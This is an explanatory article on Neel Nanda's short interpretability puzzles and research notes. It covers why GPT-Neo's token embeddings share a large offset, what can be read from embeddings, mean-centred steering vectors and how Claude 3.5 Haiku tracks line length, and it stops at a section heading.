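# Neel Nanda's short research notes and interpretability puzzles on LessWrong

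## What are these posts, and how are they used to train researchers?

Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability ("mech interp"), in which researchers examine a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to understand how it computes its outputs. In *About Me*, Nanda writes that he earned a mathematics degree and had a research job at Anthropic before taking his current job running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

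In July 2023, Nanda posted three very small pieces of research on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much AI safety work first appears. Two are puzzles about token embeddings, the learned table of numbers that a language model uses to convert text into its input. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* (2023) was up by 17 July, and *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* followed later that month. The third, a "tiny mech interp project", concerns whether the language model GPT-2 Small keeps track of which word it is in. Nanda lists it under 18 July in the index on his site. He had promised roughly one puzzle a week, but the series seems to have stopped at two. The index can't be used to check this because it omits both puzzles.

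### From text to vectors

All three posts are about the early steps in how a language model processes text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which the model receives instead of letters. A token is often a whole word with its leading space, but sometimes only a piece of a word. The cuts can look arbitrary. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps " Alexander" as a single token but splits " Neel" into " Ne" and "el".

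The vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens. The model has a learned vector for each one, called the token's embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 looks up each token's embedding in a table and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's absolute position, its place in the prompt counted in tokens. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers. Each contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. At the end, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

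Researchers treat these vectors geometrically. A direction is a line in the vector space along which, on the working hypothesis, one property varies. For example, tokens further along the "token length" direction would be longer. To compare two vectors, researchers often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, measured from the zero point. To calculate it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products are 12 and 12, which add to 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. This means they point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products add to 0, so the cosine similarity is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so it is exactly 1 for (3, 4) and (30, 40).

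A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's internal vectors. The researcher fits it on thousands of vectors with known answers, then tests it on new ones. If it does well, the vectors contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show whether the network uses that information. To test that, researchers usually use ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the internal activity, such as one direction in the residual stream, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

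### The puzzles as exercises

Nanda wrote the puzzles for the people he was training at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. He gave them the first puzzle in their first or second week. When a reader asked how long it had taken them, he guessed an hour but said it probably varied a lot. MATS is now a funded twelve-week fellowship, with the next cohort due in January 2027. According to its *Neel Nanda* profile, he has worked with about sixty scholars.

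The first puzzle, which fits on one screen, shows a histogram of the cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings in GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters. The average is above 0.9, and Nanda asks whether this is surprising and why it happens. A bonus question adds the same plot for GPT-2 Small, where the average is nearer 0.3. Ten lines of Python load the model, pick 5,000 tokens at random, scale each embedding to length 1 and multiply the resulting matrix by its transpose to get 25 million cosines. Nanda's answer is underneath in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that nobody reads it by accident. He explains that cosine similarity depends on where the zero point lies, and draws the general lesson that such metrics should be used with care.

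Nanda told one reader that solvers need to know only that a language model is a stack of matrix multiplications and non-linearities, and that tokens enter through a lookup table. The comments partly support him. One reader, who had only skimmed some papers in the field and said they half understood them, worked out in a few lines that all the embeddings might share an added constant and that the later layers could cope with it, which is close to Nanda's answer. Another suspected the placement of a normalisation step. A third wrote at length about algebraic structures that have no zero element, and Nanda called it the first correct answer he had seen. One commenter, also in rot13, suggested replacing the puzzle with plots that contain more than about one bit of information.

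The second puzzle is more open-ended. Nanda reports a few properties that he could read from an embedding table, such as the number of characters in a token, and asks why a model would need to store them. He also provides a notebook with templates for three kinds of search (a numerical property, a yes-or-no property, a relationship between pairs of tokens) and invites readers to find more. His suggestions include whether a token is a first name, whether it is unusually common in German, and what level of indentation it marks in code. This part has no hidden answer. One reader tried the character-count direction in a different model, ran an ablation and posted the code. The result was new to Nanda, which is unusual for a training exercise, and he replied that his own interventions had come out differently.

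### An afternoon's work, in public

The tiny project differs from the other exercises because Nanda was the one practising. He and a fellow researcher, Wes Gurnee, spent an afternoon on the word-position question. A linear probe on GPT-2 Small's residual stream suggested that the model does keep some record of word position, most clearly for the first few words. Nanda then wrote up the work quickly, as practice in being less of a perfectionist. He banned himself from running code while he wrote, so he could not supply the probe's accuracy, which he had forgotten to note down. He also acknowledged that he had looked at only one layer, used one fixed opening text, and not balanced word position against absolute position, and that he had no evidence that the model uses what the probe found. He then gave a longer list of experiments for anyone who wanted to continue the work.

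Nanda started his blog as an exercise in overcoming perfectionism, and for the same reason he once wrote a post a day for a month, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In November 2022 he filmed himself doing research for *Real-Time Research Recording* (Nanda, 2022). He trained a toy transformer (the type of network behind present language models) to predict the previous token without positional embeddings, and found that a two-layer model can still learn to infer positions. He kept the confused parts in the video, including fifteen minutes spent on unexplained spikes in the training loss. He acknowledged that he had picked a small, self-contained question that would make a good example, and that he would not have released the video if it had been too much of a mess.

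The comments on that recording contain about the best evidence for and against publishing this way. A viewer opened the notebook and traced the spikes to a single word of code. The multiplier on the learning rate should have climbed to 1 over the first hundred training steps and stayed there. Nanda had taken the larger of 1 and step/100 instead of the smaller, so the multiplier stayed at 1 until step 100 and then grew without limit, reaching 10 at step 1,000. The viewer changed "max" to "min" and got a much smoother curve. A polished paper, published months later, rarely gets such quick feedback. But another commenter, Arthur Conmy, pointed to a paper from earlier in 2022 that had already shown the effect across different architectures and datasets. Nanda had not seen it, whereas an author working more slowly would probably have searched the literature first.

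Nanda argues mainly that the alternative to a rough post was no post, since he was never going to do the careful version of the tiny project, and that a rough post gives other people something to build on. By mid-August 2023, two other LessWrong posts had linked to the first puzzle. In a comment on the tiny project, a reader with a background in hacking and start-ups welcomed the experiment, calling fast feedback a great strength of both fields and just what alignment research needs. Anthropic's interpretability team does something similar in *Circuits Updates* (2024), where it shares minor points that it expects never to turn into papers and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

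However, people in a hurry tend to skip controls first, and a missing control can invalidate the result. In the tiny project, later words also tend to sit at later token positions, so a probe could score fairly well from absolute position alone. Anyone can also cite "GPT-2 tracks word position" without mentioning the flaws listed in the post. Nanda responds to this concern by listing those flaws and asking readers at the top of the post to discount everything heavily. That protects people who read the post, but it does little for a reader two citations away, who needs somebody to rerun the experiment properly.

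### Toy models with a whole algorithm inside

Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA coding tutorials from which many newcomers learn the field's methods, ran a series of monthly challenges in a different format. He trained a very small transformer on an algorithmic task, released it, and invited people to explain how it worked. One of these models classified the running total of a sequence of numbers as positive, negative or zero. An attention head cannot add the numbers directly because its attention weights sum to 1, but it can average them. The model's only head spread its attention evenly over the sequence so far and wrote the running mean into the residual stream along a single direction. The mean has the same sign as the total, but it is hard to tell from zero when the sequence is long and the total is small. For example, a total of 1 after twenty numbers gives a mean of 0.05. The MLP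 sharpened the distinction between these small means and zero. The winning solver also showed that a model can reach 100% accuracy on this task without an MLP, which McDougall had not expected.

McDougall stopped making these after a few months, when his job took up his time. David Bau's research group at Northeastern University revived the format in April 2026, crediting him, in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*. The first, Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), consists of two attention-only models that pick the largest number in a list. The easy version uses numbers from 0 to 9, each a single token. The harder one uses numbers up to 99, split into separate digits, so the model has to combine the 4 and the 7 in some way before it can compare 47 with 51. The May puzzle, Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), is a model that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Solvers had until the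 end of the month to submit a clean notebook with labelled plots and a readable argument. The lab paused the puzzles for the summer and announced a new one for September.

These models are tiny. The counting model has 9,600 parameters, all of which can be accounted for using the specification in Enouen's *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*. Its vectors have 32 entries. Each of its two attention layers needs four 32-by-32 matrices, which makes 8,192 parameters in all, and the tables that convert its 22 possible tokens to vectors and back take the remaining 1,408. GPT-2 Small's embedding table alone is about four thousand times the size of the whole counting model.

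The puzzles are appealing because their models are small. In a recorded lab meeting in March 2026, one member argued that nobody ever fully understands a real model, whereas with these "you can really understand what's going on" (Bau Lab, 2026). The same member hoped the puzzles would give practice to the many students who write in asking to do research, and give the lab a sample of their work. The claim about understanding is optimistic. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes similar toy models at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, where the largest model that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. Their standard is strict, though, and a solver can learn a lot from working out which head does what without coming close to it.

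Unlike these toy challenges, Nanda's puzzles don't require a complete explanation of a model. Each is a narrow question about a model trained on ordinary text. Nanda's interests have since moved further away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, McDougall and six co-authors describe how the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. The toy challenges therefore give researchers practice in fully explaining a model, a goal that their inventor's team no longer puts first.

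### Small projects in Nanda's later advice

Nanda still recommends small projects. In December 2022, he advised newcomers in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* to spend at least a third of their time writing code, since a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes. In the timetable he sets out in his September 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they may as well pick another problem. Each project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour. After that stage, they move on to sprints of one or two weeks, and by default they drop the project after each sprint unless it looks truly promising. When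 a reader wondered how long to deliberate before choosing a field, Nanda recommended spending a weekend on a small project rather than reading more.

Nanda is more cautious about publishing in the guide than he was in July 2023. He says the first projects need no public write-up, but later ones do, because research that nobody reads does no good and public work is the best credential for someone without a position. He also warns that being convinced of a result is very different from its being true, and says he thinks better of people who publish a careful negative result than of those who exaggerate a positive one.

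Nanda now also uses small projects to select applicants. In his 2025 call for MATS applications, he asked candidates to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. Around 32 went on to five weeks online, where they did projects lasting several days and then a two-week sprint in pairs. About eight of those continued to twelve weeks in person. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same figures for the following round.

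It is hard to say whether exercises like these teach well. The direct evidence for the puzzles is Nanda's remark that they "seemed well received" by his scholars. Garrett Baker, who watched the recording, realised from it that he had been multiplying and graphing matrices with no theory of what the network was doing, and so had never known what to do with an interesting picture. Five other people watched it together, pausing to predict what came next. The Bau Lab member who spoke for the new puzzles said that McDougall's challenges first made interpretability fun. All these people chose to take part and liked it enough to say so, so their accounts may not be typical.

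The only number comes from participants' own ratings of Nanda's five-week online phase, which the median participant values at 1.5 to 2.5 times whatever they would otherwise have done with the time. These participants had won their places in a competition, and they rated the five weeks as a whole, so the effect of the small projects can't be separated from that of the talks, the company of other participants or the stipend. The scholars' later success is also hard to interpret, because Nanda had twice selected them for promise. He says that his recent scholars have all published at a leading machine learning conference, several of them after starting with almost no experience. He also noticed a marked improvement in his scholars' work over half a year, and gave much of the credit to the language models that help them write code.

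## Why do GPT-Neo's token embeddings all point the same way?

The average cosine similarity between GPT-Neo's token embeddings is above 0.9. For random vectors in a space of 768 dimensions it would be near zero, since two such vectors are nearly always close to right angles. For GPT-2 Small, a model of about the same size and design, it is nearer 0.3. Nanda's answer to *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* is that GPT-Neo's mean vector, the average of all its token embeddings, is very large. A typical token embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the mean, so each embedding is mostly the same vector, plus a much smaller part that differs from token to token.

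### One large vector in every embedding

A made-up vocabulary of four tokens can reproduce the effect. Their embeddings are (10, 3, 0), (10, −3, 0), (10, 0, 3) and (10, 0, −3), so the mean is (10, 0, 0) and each embedding has a squared length of 109. The dot product of the first and third embeddings is 100, so their cosine similarity is 100/109, or about 0.92. Subtracting the mean from every embedding, which is called centring, turns these two into (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.

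Each embedding can be written as the mean plus a remainder. If the remainders are nearly at right angles to the mean and to each other, the dot product of any two embeddings is approximately the squared length of the mean. Dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings gives their cosine, which is therefore about the square of a typical embedding's cosine with the mean. A cosine of 0.95 with the mean implies a pairwise cosine of 0.90, which agrees with the histogram. GPT-2's pairwise cosine of 0.3 implies a cosine of about 0.55 with its own mean, so GPT-2 has an offset too. Its mean is about two-thirds as long as a typical remainder, while GPT-Neo's is about three times as long.

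Nanda had worked this out before he posed it as a puzzle. In a thread in Arora's *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, Aryaman Arora, another interpretability researcher, told him that GPT-Neo's embeddings had an average pairwise cosine of 0.96. Nanda doubted the number, guessed that only a massive constant offset could produce it, and checked. The average embedding had length 11.4 and the mean vector had length 11. The ratio 11/11.4 is 0.965, and its square is 0.93, exactly the average cosine he measured. By Pythagoras, the part that distinguishes one token from another is only about 3 long.

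After Nanda subtracted the mean, the average cosine fell to 0.0024. An average near zero is expected whatever structure the embeddings have, because centred vectors add up to zero and their positive and negative dot products must roughly cancel. The average absolute cosine was 0.18, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.03. Centring therefore removes the offset but leaves a lot of structure, which is the subject of Nanda's second puzzle.

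Each model uses one table both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so one can pass a token's embedding straight to the output step and see which token scores highest. In GPT-2 this is nearly always the token itself, but Arora had found that in GPT-Neo it was always the token with the longest embedding. The lengths above make this plausible. A token gains about 3 × 3 = 9 points from matching its own remainder, but an embedding that reaches one unit further along the mean direction gains 11 points against every input.

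### Where the zero point lies

The zero point of an embedding table has no inherent meaning, so Nanda usually centres his data, though he says this is not a universal rule. He is similarly cautious about zero ablation, which replaces a model's internal activations with zeros. In GPT-Neo's embedding space, the zero vector is about 11 units from any token, while the mean is about 3 units away. If a model performs worse after zero ablation, the cause may be the loss of the information under study, or it may be an input unlike anything in the model's training.

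The commenter whose answer Nanda called the first correct one started from the well-known word arithmetic in which king − man + woman lands near queen. This works whatever offset the embeddings share, because the offset is added twice and subtracted once, so the result contains it once, as every other word's embedding does. A space where such combinations make sense but no point is special is called an affine space. Averages also make sense there, so one can choose the average of the data as the origin. The commenter compared this to physics, where an object is at rest only relative to another object.

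Arora still found the offset odd because it seemed inefficient for GPT-Neo's later layers to have to work around it. Nanda thinks the inefficiency is negligible. Each layer has learned constants, called biases, that can cancel a fixed vector. GPT-Neo also adds a position vector to every token embedding, so subtracting a constant vector from all the token embeddings and adding it to all the position vectors would leave the sums unchanged.

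Nanda suspects that the offset's purpose, if it has one, involves LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. A month later, in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, Ole Jorgensen (ojorgensen, 2023) guessed more specifically that the offset helps later layers distinguish weak signals from strong ones. Rescaling turns a weak "loving" signal and a strong one into the same vector if nothing else is present. But if both come with an offset of length 10 at right angles to them, a signal of strength 0.5 makes up 0.05 of the rescaled vector and one of strength 5 makes up 0.45. No experiment supports either guess. Jorgensen also noticed that in GPT-2 XL the similarity is low in the embeddings and rises sharply after the first layer, so a model can acquire an offset later even when its embedding table has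 little of one.

### How training can move the mean

Nanda said he had no great explanation for the offset. If the embedding tables were initialised randomly in the ordinary way, training must produce it, because the average of 50,000 random vectors is only about 1/224 as long as a single one. Initialisation therefore wouldn't explain the difference between the two models, though one reader wondered whether it did.

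Language researchers had been studying the effect for years under the name anisotropy, which means that the vectors favour some directions over others. Gao and colleagues described it in 2019 as embeddings crowding into a narrow cone. In 2021 Biś and colleagues traced most of it to a shift shared by all the embeddings. They attributed the shift to a "common enemy" effect, in which each training step moves every wrong token's embedding away from the model's current final vector.

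Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found that explanation incomplete. The model scores each token by the dot product of the final vector h with that token's output embedding, then turns the scores into probabilities. Under plain gradient descent, the correct token's embedding moves by (1 − its probability) × h, and every other token's moves by (− its probability) × h. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct, the moves are +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, which add to zero. The wrong tokens outnumber the correct one, but their combined moves exactly cancel its move, so the mean embedding stays where it was.

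Adam, the training rule behind most language models, breaks this balance. It divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so each token effectively gets its own step size. With step sizes of 1, 2 and 3, the same three moves become +0.5h, −0.6h and −0.6h, which sum to −0.7h. The error is systematically away from h because rare tokens are nearly always among the wrong answers, and Adam enlarges their steps. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared gradient Adam tracks is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so a token that is 100 times rarer takes steps about ten times as large.

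To test this, they trained GPT-2-style models with ordinary Adam and with a modified version, Coupled Adam, that uses one shared step size across the vocabulary for the embeddings. For the models with 125 million parameters, they compared the length of the mean vector with the average length of an embedding:

| Training tokens | Ordinary Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 |
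| 10 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 |

Plain gradient descent with momentum on the embeddings also kept the ratio at 0.01 to 0.02. This is strong evidence because the models differ only in how training updates the embedding table. Squaring a ratio of 0.82 gives an average pairwise cosine of about 0.67, which is well over halfway from GPT-2's value to GPT-Neo's.

The modified models also did much better on tests that compare cosine similarities with people's ratings of how alike two words are. After 20 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.57, against 0.05 with ordinary Adam. Some of that gap could come from the zero-point problem, since a cosine measured from a displaced origin is a poor measure of similarity even when the remainders are good. The gains in prediction were smaller, and in the larger models Coupled Adam did slightly worse than ordinary Adam until the training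 data was about four times the usual amount for the model's size.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, has since proved which training rules keep the mean fixed. They include any rule that only adds up past gradients, as well as Muon, a newer rule that works on whole matrices. Under Adam and its relatives, the mean moves at each step by minus the learning rate times the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the tokens' averaged gradients and their step sizes. In the three-token example, that covariance is 0.7/3 times h, which gives the same shift as adding up the moves by hand.

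Subtracting the same vector from every output embedding doesn't change the model's predictions, because it changes every score by the same amount and only differences between scores affect the probabilities. But a shared shift can still cause errors if it makes the scores large, because computers store large numbers less precisely. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example in which one token has a score of 128.5 and ten have a score of 128. The top token should have a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128.

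Their remedy is to centre the output embeddings by subtracting the mean after every training step. To test whether this steadies training, they trained models of five sizes at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss typically rose above its best value as the learning rate changed. For the largest model, with 221 million parameters, the rise was 0.41 without any safeguard and 0.06 with centring. Capping the scores directly worked about as well (0.07).

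### Does this explain the gap between GPT-Neo and GPT-2?

The Adam account explains the puzzle only in part. It concerns output embeddings, whereas the puzzle plots input embeddings. Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation lists shared embeddings as the default, so the two are the same table in GPT-Neo. But GPT-2 shares its table too, so sharing can explain why both models have an offset but not why one is so much larger.

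The output-side explanation can be checked against recent models. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) measured the average pairwise cosine, before centring, in six of them. The last column below comes from applying the squaring rule in reverse.

| Model | Average pairwise cosine | Implied cosine with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3 | 0.55 |
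| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base have separate input and output tables, and their input embeddings are the least shifted, as one would expect if the push comes from the output side. But they are also far larger than the small models at the top, and size seems to matter by itself. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters had ratios of only 0.40 to 0.45 under ordinary Adam.

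The puzzle's arithmetic suggests that GPT-OSS-120B has very long embeddings, not extremely anisotropic ones. Its pairwise cosine of 0.05 means that the mean vector is only about a fifth as long as a typical embedding. Shravan singles the model out as extremely anisotropic because its mean vector has length 22, about sixty times that of Llama's, but that comparison doesn't divide each mean's length by the length of the vectors it averages.

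The remaining possible cause is the training settings. In a small language model, Kar tracked the average output score, which drifts along with the mean embedding. It moved by 47 when Adam's running average covered roughly the last 20 steps (beta2 = 0.95), but by only 8 when it covered roughly the last 1,000 (beta2 = 0.999). Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, reduced the shift of 47 to 16. Different training settings could therefore give two models of the same design very different offsets.

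The configuration file *gpt3 PAR small 256*, from a related GPT-Neo run, sets beta2 to 0.95, weight decay to 0.1 and enough steps for about 300 billion tokens. If the released 125M model used similar values, the short average from the low beta2 and the long training run would both make a large offset more likely. This is a guess without GPT-2's settings for comparison. Arora recalled that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), which is another possible difference. The bonus question is still open, and training two small models that differ only in beta2 would be a good start on it.

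### Centring in steering vectors

The zero-point lesson soon proved useful in activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while a model runs to push its output towards some property. The simplest way to get such a vector is to average the model's activations over texts that have the property. ojorgensen did this in a middle layer of GPT-2 XL with 200 ChatGPT-written fantasy stories, and with science fiction and sports stories. To interpret each average, he looked up the output tokens it favoured most. The top seven were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After he subtracted the mean activation over ordinary text, the top tokens included "Elven", "warrior" and "enchantment" for fantasy, and "cosmic" and "interstellar" for science fiction. The sports tokens were still muddled, but subtracting the average over stories of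 various genres instead produced "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

He called this evidence anecdotal, and a proper test followed within months. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) steered the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J to do six simple tasks without examples, such as naming a country's capital. Centring the steering vectors at layer 15 raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation, and the other four improved slightly. Centring did not help at every layer. If removing the offset were the whole explanation, centring should have helped most where the offset was most pronounced, but it did not.

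The puzzle deserves only modest credit for this. The August post links to it as one of several demonstrations that a model's activity is not centred on zero. The paper's stated direct inspiration is work by Mu and Viswanath, who had already shown in 2018 that word vectors become more useful after subtracting their mean and a few dominant directions.

By 2025 and 2026, most steering work routinely removed the offset, often without mentioning it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference in means as a widely used estimator. It subtracts the average activity over texts without a property from the average over texts with it, which cancels any offset common to both. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) use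 the same subtraction on pairs of examples.

With more than two categories, one has to choose what to subtract. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) calculates the vector for a language by taking its average activity, subtracting the average for all the other languages in the study, and rescaling the result to length 1. If each language counts equally, this gives the same direction as subtracting the overall mean. The weighting matters when the categories differ in size. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) subtracts the mean of the category means. With 900 prompts in one category and 100 in another, this point is halfway between the two category means, whereas the ordinary mean would be nine-tenths of the way from the smaller category's mean to the larger's.

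## What can be read from a token's embedding, and does the model use it?

In *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, Nanda starts from word2vec, the 2013 method for learning word vectors that made king-and-queen arithmetic famous. In a made-up space with one dimension for royalty and one for gender, man could be (0, 1), woman (0, −1), king (1, 1) and queen (1, −1). Man minus woman and king minus queen are then both (0, 2). Adding this difference to the vector for a female word gives the vector for its male counterpart, so the same direction can be reused across word pairs.

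Nanda reports that a linear regression on a language model's token embeddings recovers the number of characters in a token very cleanly, provided one first removes absurd tokens such as a run of 512 spaces. The embeddings also strongly represent whether a token begins with a space. He also averaged the difference between the embeddings of countries and their capitals, using only names that are single tokens. This average explained 18.58% of the variance for countries he had left out, compared with 0.25% for a random vector.

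### How far the three findings go

The post doesn't name the model or define "variance explained". Nanda's caveat about cosine similarity suggests he squared the cosine between the average difference and each new pair's difference. If so, 18.58% corresponds to a cosine of 0.43, and 0.25% to 0.05. He concedes true word2vec structure should come closer to 100%. He also notes that word2vec arithmetic needs differences of constant length, which cosine similarity doesn't measure, though he suspects length matters little for a yes-or-no property.

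A random vector is a weak baseline here. The average of the differences is the average capital minus the average country, so it would be the same if every country were paired with the wrong capital. Much of the 18.58% could therefore come from a general contrast between cities and countries, with no specific link between France and Paris. Repeating the calculation with shuffled pairs would show how much.

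Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used a stricter test, which the arithmetic passes only if the right word is the one nearest to the result. They took vectors from inside the layers of Llama-2-7b, not from its embedding table, and accuracy was about 50% at best. When they first transformed the vectors using the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings, accuracy rose to about what the model achieves when prompted with the same task.

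Similarly, a successful regression on token length can't show that length is a numerical property, as Nanda describes it, with the same step leading from three characters to four and from four to five. Suppose a model gave each length its own direction, with (1, 0, 0) for one character, (0, 1, 0) for two and (0, 0, 1) for three. A weighted sum with weights 1, 2 and 3 would still recover every length perfectly. Comparing the steps distinguishes the two arrangements. If the lengths lie on a line, the step from one character to two points the same way as the step from two to three, so their cosine similarity is 1. With separate directions, the steps are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and their cosine similarity is −0.5.

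*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that short words tend to be common function words such as "of", while long words tend to be rarer and have more specific meanings. A regression that predicts length could therefore get some of its accuracy from frequency or meaning.

### Why a model would need spaces and lengths

A forum thread, *BPE tokenizers and spaces before words*, gives the example "Hello how are you puppetter [sic]". GPT-2's tokenizer splits this into "Hello", " how", " are", " you", " puppet" and "ter". Only the missing space shows that "ter" continues the previous word. The vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without its space. In Hugging Face's documentation, "Hello" is number 15496 and " Hello" is 18435. Predicting a token therefore also means predicting whether the current word is over. One reader of the puzzle pointed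 out that a model without this information would run its words together. The space also marks where a new word begins, which a model would need to count words.

Token length matters wherever text has a visual layout. Readers gave the examples of ASCII art, plain-text tables, crosswords and Python code, whose lines are supposed to stay within 80 characters. In all of these, the model needs the total length of a run of tokens. The six tokens above have 5, 4, 4, 4, 7 and 3 characters, or 27 in total.

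A commenter, abhatt349, used this to explain why a model might store length along one line. The model could then add a new token's length to a running total by adding vectors. Separate categories would store about ten common lengths more efficiently, but the model would need a lookup table with an entry for every combination of total and token length. With totals in the hundreds and token lengths up to about 10, the table would have thousands of entries. The commenter also thought the limited information that attention heads can carry between positions might be an obstacle, and would not have confidently predicted the outcome.

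Like the head in McDougall's toy model, an attention head can only average what it reads. To get a total length of 27 characters from an average of 4.5, the model also needs the number of tokens, which is six in this case.

### Readable but not necessarily used

Eric J. Michaud, a physics PhD student at MIT, tested whether pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, uses the length direction. The model can continue text with lines of roughly constant width by predicting newlines in the right places. Removing the length direction from the embeddings hardly changed the line breaks, and adding more of it had no significant effect either, though Michaud had expected it to be part of the mechanism. Nanda replied that in the model he was studying, intervening on the direction mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters. Neither gave figures. Both wondered whether there might be several length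 directions.

An intervention like Michaud's can test whether a model uses what a probe can read. If the intervention has no effect, the model may not use token length, or it may get token length from somewhere else.

Information can also be present without reaching the output. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested small open models from 2024 on questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear probes could read letter counts from the early and middle layers. The researchers copied activity between prompts and traced part of the failure to the last two layers, mainly their MLPs, which lowered the score of the correct answer.

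### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the line-breaking mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wes Gurnee had been Nanda's partner on the tiny project. In one of their examples, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a newline, although a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

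The model begins with the lengths of the tokens. The researchers averaged the token embeddings separately for each length from 1 to 14 characters. These averages form a rough circle rather than a straight line, and the circle also wavers up and down in a third dimension. Together, the three dimensions account for 70% of the variation between the averages.

Attention heads in the first two layers then estimate how many characters the line has so far. They use the last newline as an anchor, which gets around the averaging problem. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline. After that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Take an invented head that stays on the newline for five tokens and can then look back over ten. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head is on the newline, its output favours a count of about 5 × 4 = 20. Once it has left the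 newline completely, at least 15 tokens have gone by, and its output favours about 60. The head then corrects its estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Each head switches at a different point, so together they give a much finer estimate than any one of them. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R-squared of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97. (R-squared is the share of the variation in the true count that the prediction accounts for.)

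Next, other heads compare this count with the line width, which the model stores at the newline tokens. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count of 50 and a width of 50 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The weights of these "boundary heads" rotate the two sets of vectors so that they align almost perfectly, but with a small offset. As a result, a head attends strongly to the newline when the count is a little below the width, whatever the width is. One boundary head's output doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

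Finally, the model compares the number of remaining characters with the length of the word it is about to predict. It stores these two numbers in directions nearly at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Counting the space and full stop, "aluminum" is at (8, 10) and "tin" is at (8, 5). A straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied a boundary of this kind to real text, it ranked a true line break above an ordinary position 91% of the time. They didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that take more than one token.

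If pythia-70m works similarly, this mechanism suggests two explanations for Michaud's null result. Removing one direction from a circle leaves the other, so much of the length information would survive. Even without any length information, the heads could get a rough count by multiplying the number of tokens by four. Nobody seems to have checked either explanation in that model.

### Why one dimension is not enough

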